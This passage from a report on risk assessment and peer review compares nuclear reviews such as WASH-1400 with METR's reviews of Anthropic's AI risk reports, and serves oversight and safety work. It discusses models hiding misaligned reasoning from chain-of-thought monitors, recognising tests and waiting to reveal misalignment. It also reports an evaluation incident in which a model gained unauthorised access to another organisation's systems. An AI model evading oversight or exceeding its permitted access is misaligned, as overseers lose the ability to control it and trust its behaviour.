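The answers differ by a factor of more than 180, so the formula cannot precisely replace the original estimate. But leaving out the failure term sets it to zero, which is also a guess and the hardest one to defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares AI with the *Challenger* decision, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and someone still had to decide whether to launch.

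Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid every action just because any action might conceivably end the world. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that their argument might be wrong. In one of their examples, the formula raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that this correction is mistaken should still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

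Historical data can guide the guesses to some extent. Benjamin and colleagues used data on rockets, reactors and other machinery to suggest a margin to add to the known risk, covering risks that analysts do not know about or underrate. The margin is zero for a system that has completed at least 125 flights or equivalent cycles, with evidence that its risk has levelled off. It is about four times the known risk when an organisation develops new technology under significant time pressure and treats cost or schedule as at least as important as safety. Under extreme pressure it is up to nine times. If a frontier developer falls into one of the last two groups, a known risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes a total of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000.

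This rule has two weaknesses that matter for AI. Because the margin is a multiple of the known risk, an analyst who overlooks more scenarios gets a smaller margin when a larger one is needed. Most of the data also come from rockets that failed often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. The formula's failure term does not shrink when the analyst overlooks something, but the formula has less history behind it. A regulator can calculate both and examine the analysis closely if the results differ widely.

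The field can also build its own base rate for failed arguments. For every risk assessment that an AI developer publishes, someone could record whether a later correction, incident or outside review overturned a step that the conclusion needed. If that happened to 4 of the first 20, a regulator would have good reason to reject a claim that the next argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The record would be much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is when an argument fails, so the regulator should ask its panel for that figure separately, before the panel sees how it affects the total.

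## Running an independent peer review

A risk estimate needs an allowance for the chance that its argument is faulty, and the size of that allowance depends partly on who has checked the argument for mistakes. In an independent peer review, the regulator gives the risk model and its evidence to people who took no part in the analysis and gain nothing from its conclusion. The reviewers judge whether the analysts have justified the estimate, and don't need to produce one of their own.

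### What the reviewers check

Suppose a developer submits the simplest version of the safeguard analysis, which puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. The reviewers first compare its scope with the decision it has to support. If the regulator is deciding about every copy of models A and B, but the analysis covers only the copies that customers use, it omits the company's internal copies, and better numbers in the rest of the analysis will not correct that omission.

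Next the reviewers trace the data to their origin. The 10 percent failure rate for monitoring might come from 2 misses in 20 planted attempts. The 95 percent interval then runs from about 1 to 32 percent, and at the upper end the annual risk is about 1 in 3,200. To check the logic, the reviewers repeat the calculation, look for missing branches and identify the assumptions about earlier events behind each probability. They also check whether the stated range covers uncertainty in the model's structure as well as its inputs.

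Finally, reviewers compare the summary with the analysis, because many decision makers will read only the summary. This step should catch mistakes like the one in Anthropic's system card, which gives one alignment rating in the summary and another in the body.

American nuclear reviewers call their results "facts and observations" and divide them into findings and suggestions. A regulator mainly needs to know which problems could change its decision. A review of the safeguard analysis might produce this list.

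| Problem | Effect on the estimate | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| No branch for a stolen administrator account | 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 900 | A corrected event tree and a joint test of the safeguards |
| Only 20 planted attempts behind the monitoring figure | Could be as high as 1 in 3,200 | Several hundred more attempts, or a wider range |
| Summary omits the assumption that humans review the AI's work | None, but readers may rely on the figure where nobody reviews the work | A corrected summary |
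| Data sources are hard to find | None known | An index |

The first three are findings and the last is a suggestion. The analysts should correct each finding or explain why it doesn't matter, and then someone who did not make the correction should check it. For example, a new branch for the stolen account would be wrong if the analysts forgot that the account also defeats human review. Reviewers who join early, as SSHAC's participatory panels do, can catch such mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

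### The Reactor Safety Study

WASH-1400 is a good test of this procedure because reviewers examined it before and after publication. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, began the study in 1972 under MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, against 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It also estimated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. It gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

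These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. Rasmussen's team explained this in a footnote and discussed later cancers separately in the text, but labelled the charts "fatalities". Several reviewers of the draft had asked for "early fatalities" instead, but the team did not make the change.

Some of the early reviewers were close to the study. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation, told Rasmussen that the agency's regulatory staff were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low, although they found parts of the consequence calculation optimistic. When the final version appeared, the newly created NRC issued a press release calling it "soundly based and impressive."

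Critics in Congress and elsewhere were not satisfied, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved. They worked for a year and took testimony from the industry, the NRC's staff and outside scientists.

### What the Lewis committee found

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use them more widely. They could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error ranges were much too narrow. They also called the executive summary a poor description of the study.

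Several of the reviewers' detailed criticisms required only the study's own numbers. For example, Rasmussen's team wrote that if radioactive strontium leaked through groundwater into a fairly small river, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit. But the leak released more than 100 curies a day, and the river carried 13,000 cubic feet of water a second, or about 32 billion litres a day. That gives a concentration of about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the limit at the time.

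The earthquake analysis had two logical errors. The team assumed that at least two safety systems must fail before the core melts, but forgot to multiply by the number of possible pairs. Ten systems, for example, form 45 pairs.

The team had also estimated the chance of a joint failure with a "square root" shortcut, which takes the square root of the product of the lowest and highest possible values. For the three AI safeguards, the lowest value is 1 in 1,000, if they fail independently, and the highest is 1 in 10, if they always fail together, so the shortcut gives 1 in 100. This is close to the correct 1 in 90 by coincidence. The shortcut uses no evidence about how the failures are connected, so it would give the same answer if nobody could ever steal an administrator account. Analysts need that evidence most, because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once.

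To show that fault trees work, the team had presented 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the prediction. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part with a known failure rate. The cases therefore provide little evidence that fault trees work for a reactor.

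None of this revealed the true probability of a core melt. An interviewer in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure it, and he replied, "That's exactly right." The largest commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record supported an upper limit of 1 in 100 per year, while the study claimed 1 in 20,000. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a committee member, doubted that any use of the method could justify high confidence in a figure so far below that limit.

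Other reviewers with the same material were more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's numbers were most likely pessimistic, and at most four times too optimistic. Core melts later occurred worldwide at four times the predicted rate, though there have been too few to settle the question. Both EPRI, which represented the power companies, and the regulator's own staff had an interest in a reassuring answer. But the reviewers also disagreed because none of them could look up the quantities in dispute.

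### Why the first round of reviews failed

EPRI said its 1975 reviews had covered essentially the same issues as the Lewis committee, in greater detail. If so, most of the criticism was available three years before the NRC acted on it.

Lewis and colleagues gave several reasons for this failure. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, so readers had to search the main volume and the appendices to find how the team had treated a subject. Few organisations could afford to review a project of that size, and the review period was short. Many comments were about whether nuclear power was acceptable at all, which drew attention away from the technical questions. Much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where Lewis and colleagues thought people surely had some inhibitions about criticising the study.

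The study's staff also answered many comments defensively. One company told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version. Its own breakdown suggests 27, because it considered 14 adequately answered and another 4 adequately revised. Lewis and colleagues quoted the figure of 34 without endorsing it, but they agreed that the response to valid criticism had been weak.

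In its 1975 press release, the NRC said that the team had carefully considered all the comments, which ran to more than 1,800 pages. A list of findings, with the team's response to each and an independent check of every correction, would have been much better evidence that the reviews had worked.

### The regulator's retreat and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the committee's findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. The commissioners did not reject the whole study, and in the same statement they supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

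Their instructions to the staff are an example of accepting an analysis for a limited purpose. The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, if they took the committee's criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who compared reactors with other dangers had to state how uncertain the figures were. The staff also had to attach the committee's review to any copy of the study they sent out, and identify which past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

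Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with an interruption to normal operation. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified all three problems (disturbances in operation, small losses of coolant and human error) as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this result.

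The accident therefore improved the method's reputation, because the study had drawn attention to the right kinds of failure while regulators were putting much of their effort elsewhere. The accident gave much weaker support to the figure of 1 in 20,000, since a single accident is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

PRA then became a normal part of regulation, with review as a routine step. The NRC commissioned a peer review of its draft of NUREG-1150, the successor to WASH-1400, because it considered the study's credibility critical. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA more widely in all regulatory matters.

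### Relying on reviewed quality

A regulator cannot appoint a Lewis committee for every reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, instead lets a plant's owner have its PRA reviewed against a common standard. Suppose the owner wants to test a pump every six months instead of every three and uses a PRA to show that the added risk is small. If qualified reviewers have found that the PRA meets the standard, the regulator's staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and whatever the reviewers considered doubtful, rather than examine all of it in depth.

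The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society wrote the standard. It is a consensus standard that sets out what specialists agree an acceptable PRA must contain, but not how to meet each requirement. Many requirements have several levels, called capability categories. Category II represents current good practice, and the regulator expects it to be enough for most purposes.

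The reviewers must have done the kind of work they are reviewing, not just reviewed it before. They may not review anything that they or their immediate supervisor produced or supervised. Together, they must have the knowledge to review the whole analysis. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster in the 1950s and failed partly because its statisticians did not understand the reactors and its engineers did not understand the statistics.

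The team compares the risk model with the plant's design and procedures, and walks through the plant when its layout affects the inputs. It also checks whether the results are plausible by comparing them with those of similar plants. A systematic omission means that the PRA has failed a requirement, but a few isolated errors do not. In either case, the owner must correct the problem or show that it does not affect the decision in question.

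Procedures for closing peer-review findings took longer to develop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC PRA Technical Adequacy Working Group Summary for Objective 2* (2014) noted that there was no explicit guidance on closing them. Under the current guide, an independent team can confirm that the owner of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has resolved a finding. If a finding stays open, the owner has to assess how it affects every decision that uses the PRA. A major change to the model or a newly developed method requires another peer review.

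This arrangement makes the regulator's task manageable because reviewers can judge whether an analysis meets the standard, while nobody can determine whether the accident probability is right. But an analysis can meet the standard and still get the probability wrong. The guide gives an example of good practice that is inadequate for some decisions. PRAs do not normally include pipe failures, but an owner who wants to inspect pipes less often needs a model that includes them. A reviewer who checked only for good practice would approve a model that leaves them out.

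The system also took a long time to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the first version for trial use in *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004), 29 years after WASH-1400. It is still working on guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and issued a revised trial guide for them in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

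Frontier AI has no comparable standard, and analysts have not agreed on good practice. A regulator could still start with a short list of minimum requirements. For example, requiring every developer to search for common causes of failure and test its safeguards together would have exposed the missing branch in the safeguard analysis.

### The Kansas laboratory

Reviewers sometimes reject an estimate twice. The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study dangerous animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which spreads quickly among cattle. Congress ordered a risk assessment and barred the department from spending construction money until the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

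The department's first assessment, in 2010, implied a 70 percent chance that the virus would escape and start an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. In its *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the National Research Council objected that the assessment left out the daily cleaning of rooms for large animals, as well as the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium, from which the disease could spread. The true risk might therefore have been higher than 70 percent.

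Congress ordered a revision and a second review. The 2012 revision put the chance of an escape over 50 years at 0.11 percent.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent annual probability | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 46,000 |
| What the figure covers | Outbreaks from the two riskiest scenarios | Escapes from 142 events |
| Most likely cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

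The second estimate of annual risk was about 1,100 times lower than the first, even though it covered many more events and counted escapes whether or not they led to an outbreak. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) credits the department with a much better and clearer analysis. More complete building plans may also explain some of the drop. But the reviewers concluded that much of the drop came from unsupported assumptions.

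The analysts had assumed, with little justification, that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. They had ignored ways in which one failure makes another more likely. They described their inputs as conservative, yet when sources disagreed, they sometimes used the figure that gave the lowest risk. Multiplying three probabilities that are each ten times too low gives a result a thousand times too low.

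The reviewers also found errors that overstated the risk. The analysts had based their earthquake estimate on slow shaking, which mainly threatens tall buildings, although the laboratory would be low. This error alone made the estimated probability perhaps 20 times too high. For tornadoes, they had assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all of the available virus, regardless of the building's strength.

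Errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel. In the 2012 assessment, natural hazards were about 20 times more likely than everyday operations to cause an escape, which implies roughly 1 in 48,000 a year for natural hazards and 1 in 970,000 for operations. Suppose the first figure is 20 times too high and the second 100 times too low. The corrected figures would be 1 in 970,000 for natural hazards and 1 in 9,700 for operations, so the total risk would be almost five times the published one, and nearly all of it would come from operations. A manager who relied on the original ranking might have strengthened the walls, although better training would have reduced the risk more.

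The reviewers did not calculate a replacement estimate. The analysts had presented their data and methods unevenly, so the reviewers could not reproduce many of the results or determine how far the risk was understated. They were suspicious partly because such a low risk is inconsistent with the record of most complex industrial systems. This comparison is useful when reviewers cannot test an estimate directly, but it would also cast doubt on an accurate estimate for an unusually safe laboratory.

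They judged the revised assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks. They added that they were criticizing the assessment and not the building, whose design appeared sound. Similarly, a regulator can reject an AI developer's estimate because the analysis does not justify relying on the model's safety, without concluding that the model is dangerous.

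### Assumptions that authors and reviewers share

The Kansas reviewers could recognise that the error rate was optimistic because they knew of laboratories with higher rates. Reviewers are much less likely to question an assumption they share. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that peer review does not show that work is right, only that it meets "the normal quality standards current in the trade".

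Their own review contains a possible example. None of the seven members specialised in human error, and few of the outside comments on WASH-1400 had dealt with it, although the results depended heavily on it. The committee consulted experts, who generally thought the study's estimates were well done. It thought highly of reactor operators and said the study had quite likely underrated their ability to control accidents. It also warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, which later happened at Three Mile Island. Neither the committee nor the experts it consulted could say how large this danger was.

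A standard can spread a shared assumption further. If every AI developer assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, a standard based on current good practice will probably include that assumption, and reviewers will mark it as met.

A review that finds no flaws is limited evidence that an analysis is sound, because reviewers from the same field often miss assumptions they share. Suppose a safeguard analysis has a 20 percent chance of containing one serious flaw, which is equally likely to be an ordinary mistake or an assumption shared across the field. Suppose also that reviewers from the field catch 80 percent of ordinary mistakes but only 10 percent of shared assumptions. If they find nothing, the chance that a flaw remains falls from 20 to about 12 percent.

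Using Ord and colleagues' formula and assuming a 1 in 100 risk if the argument fails, the regulator's risk estimate falls from 1 in 480 to about 1 in 770, still far above the analysis's 1 in 10,000. A second clean review by similar people would reduce the chance of a flaw only to 9.6 percent. If the second team came from another field and caught half of each kind of flaw, the chance would fall to 6.4 percent, even though that team is worse at finding ordinary mistakes.

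These catch rates are invented, but a regulator could measure the rate for ordinary mistakes by planting some, as SaferAI did with its expert. Planting a shared assumption is harder, because whoever designs the test probably shares it too. The regulator can at least ask reviewers to list the assumptions they accepted without checking, then give the list to people trained in a different field.

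## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports

A risk report is a developer's published argument about the catastrophic risk from its own models. AI developers and their reviewers have no review standard like the nuclear industry's, so they have had to improvise. Most of what they have learned so far comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### The argument for "low"

The report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July. It includes Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

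Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a wide range of situations and "context-dependent" if it appears only in particular ones. "Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine human oversight without leaving evidence.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
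| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
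| 7 | The list of threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

Claims 2 to 6 work like an event tree. For each kind of misalignment, the risk depends on how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do and how likely people are to stop it. Claim 1 supports much of the rest. Anthropic often treats its failure to find severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which makes sense only if the models could not have hidden it.

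Anthropic combines four weaker arguments to reach "very unlikely" in claim 3. It considers severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its alignment test results. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models and an examination of how Anthropic trained its current models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

Combining weak arguments is reasonable if they can fail separately. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 1 in 5 chance that such misalignment exists, and each of four arguments divides the odds by four. Together they reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose all four depend on claim 1, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being false, and that they provide no evidence if claim 1 is false. The chance is then about 1 in 48, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that claim 1 is false.

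Claim 3 matters a lot because Anthropic is less confident that safeguards would contain a pervasively misaligned model. If "somewhat likely" means safeguards have a 60 percent chance of working, they have a 40 percent chance of failing. To stay within the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000, the annual chance that such a model exists and would cause a catastrophe if not stopped must be below 1 in 4,000.

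Anthropic lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities and notice tests more often than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Models' abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as they get larger.

The report also contains about two pages of review by Claude. Claude's approval would be as circular as model A's estimate of its own sabotage risk, but any specific objections are useful because people can check them.

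The earlier ratings show how a verbal scale can hide increases in risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. If "very low" covers risks from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the risk can grow almost tenfold before the rating changes. Even in August, Anthropic thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low".

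### METR's first three reviews

The first review covered Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of its test data. It also answered an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR arranged to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR considered Anthropic's redactions to the risk report small and justified.

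METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but doubted part of the argument. The company had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might follow simple misaligned aims without writing about them in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is more likely if training has penalised the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first told METR that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the penalties might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

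The second review, in March 2026, covered the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted version, including five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. This time Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact it. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model.

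METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the rating, "very low but not negligible", but raised two main objections. Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without examining closely whether Opus 4.6 recognised them as artificial, and it had provided little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR was also uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. It wrote that it would have been less confident in the overall rating if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

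Some of the answers METR received were confidential, so readers have to trust its account of them. For example, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

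Anthropic's main evidence about the upper limit was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and METR reported in its March review that all had changed their answers.

The survey was also central to the third review, in May, which examined whether Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some results from internal monitoring. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions. This time METR learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. In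 the original version of its review, METR treats this as a significant error. METR (2026) recommends that version over the one updated for Anthropic's expected corrections.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found larger problems with the questions. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50 percent", so 16 people who each saw a 40 percent chance would have given the same result as 16 who saw no chance. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold. Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

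METR also objected that even if the survey had ruled out full automation, AI that ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction could still speed up progress enormously. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research.

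### The reviews of the August report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave the reviewers a worse impression of its monitoring than the public could have formed.

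The reviewers also doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement gives a regulator limited evidence. Suppose reviewers would agree with a "low" rating 90 percent of the time if it was right and 70 percent of the time if it was wrong. A regulator who initially gave the rating a 50 percent chance of being right should raise that to only 56 percent after the reviewers agree.

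Two weeks later, METR reviewed the same report's section on automated R&D under very different terms. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and Anthropic's researchers. It did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information.

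METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. These figures were so close to the threshold that "not yet" sounded much more certain than the evidence justified.

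METR published a separate study of the speed-up on the same day. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty was distributed across the tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

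Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In 2025, METR had seen less but could tell readers that the redactions mattered little. METR learned more from its deeper access in 2026, but readers had to rely more on its judgement.

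### Agreeing for different reasons

In these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's ratings but repeatedly found the arguments for them weak. This was roughly the opposite of the Lewis committee's review of WASH-1400, which endorsed the method but not the numbers. The table shows what METR based its agreement on instead of Anthropic's arguments.

| Review | Grounds for agreement | What would undermine them |
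|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Experience with earlier models, and Opus 4's limited abilities | A more capable model |
| March 2026 | Weeks of public use without a major incident | A new incident, or the discovery of an old one |
| May 2026 | METR's own tests, and months without reports of automated research | Better supporting software that brings out more ability |
| October 2026 | The models' limited capabilities | A more capable model |

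A regulator that accepts a rating because METR agrees with it is therefore relying more on METR's argument than on Anthropic's. METR's argument may be better, but nobody has reviewed it, and in some of these reviews it is only a few sentences long.

Uneventful use provides almost no direct evidence about the rate of catastrophes. By the rule of three, four weeks without a catastrophe are consistent with up to 39 a year. Uneventful use is better evidence about a model's abilities, because many users try to find out what a new model can do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is far more capable than its tests suggested, and that if it is, there is a 70 percent chance someone would demonstrate this within four weeks. If nobody has done so by then, the chance that the model is far more capable falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

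Four quiet weeks are weak evidence against hidden misalignment, because a model waiting for a good opportunity would look harmless in the meantime. If the chance of such misalignment is 10 percent, and a misaligned model has a 2 percent chance of revealing itself within four weeks, the quiet period lowers the 10 percent only to 9.8. METR's March review mentioned both major incidents and dramatic demonstrations of new abilities, but the four quiet weeks are good evidence only about the abilities.

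A company may also report "no major incidents" because nobody has found one yet. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding further cases of similar or greater severity.

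This did not happen in public use, so METR's March statement was still accurate, but the reviewers might have been less reassured if they had known about it. The discovery also shows a practical benefit of outside review, because a reviewer's request led to a correction that the company had not made on its own. The same happened with the question about training pressure in 2025 and the missing survey answer in May.

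Other ratings have been revised too. Anthropic raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding that some of its filters had been off for eleven months, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The earlier rating had assumed the filters were fully in place, so it was wrong even without any change in the models.

An argument that models are too limited to cause a catastrophe becomes outdated as they improve. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, a developer is a year away from a model that could cause one. If the pace doubles, that falls to six months. The October review assessed models as of 15 July and came out on 20 October, by which time more than half of those six months would have passed.

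Evidence from public use is even less helpful for models that developers do not release. Outside users had months to explore Opus 4.6, but they cannot explore Model 2 unless Anthropic releases it. Reviewers of an unreleased model need to test it directly or rely on the developer's records.

### A pilot with four companies

Besides reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR has tried assessing several companies in one exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

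METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but METR didn't need their approval to publish. This gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval. The pilot assessed each company's AI use over a fixed period instead of waiting for a new model, which is useful for assessing risks from models that may never be released to the public. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

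The main weakness was that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot tell whether only four companies joined or whether a fifth joined, disliked its private report and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is.

METR told readers about redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. Because its work depends on good relations with companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not especially relevant to the main assessment. It stood by its conclusions but did not think the pilot provided robust accountability.

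### Publishing evidence before certifying claims

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that discussion of verifying and auditing developers' safety claims has started too early. The science of how AI might escape human control is young, and Cotra considers the companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. For instance, good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to pass them. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

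Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were honest, but they could judge the conclusions for themselves.

Publication would help developers learn from one another, since competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. Independent scientists could join the debate, and they have less to gain from rapid AI development than the companies' employees do. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators. Readers could check some claims themselves. Anyone who knows that "less than 50 percent" was the lowest answer available in the staff survey can see, without METR's help, that 16 such answers cannot support a rating of "very low".

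A developer that makes structured safety claims commits itself to a position that others can challenge. It divides its case into claims, gives the evidence for each and says which ones the conclusion depends on. This let METR say in March exactly which claim it was unsure of, rather than approve or reject the whole report. METR also asked Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. If one did, the argument that Claude could do little damage inside other AI companies would be much weaker. A large collection of published data might not have revealed that the case depended on this assumption.

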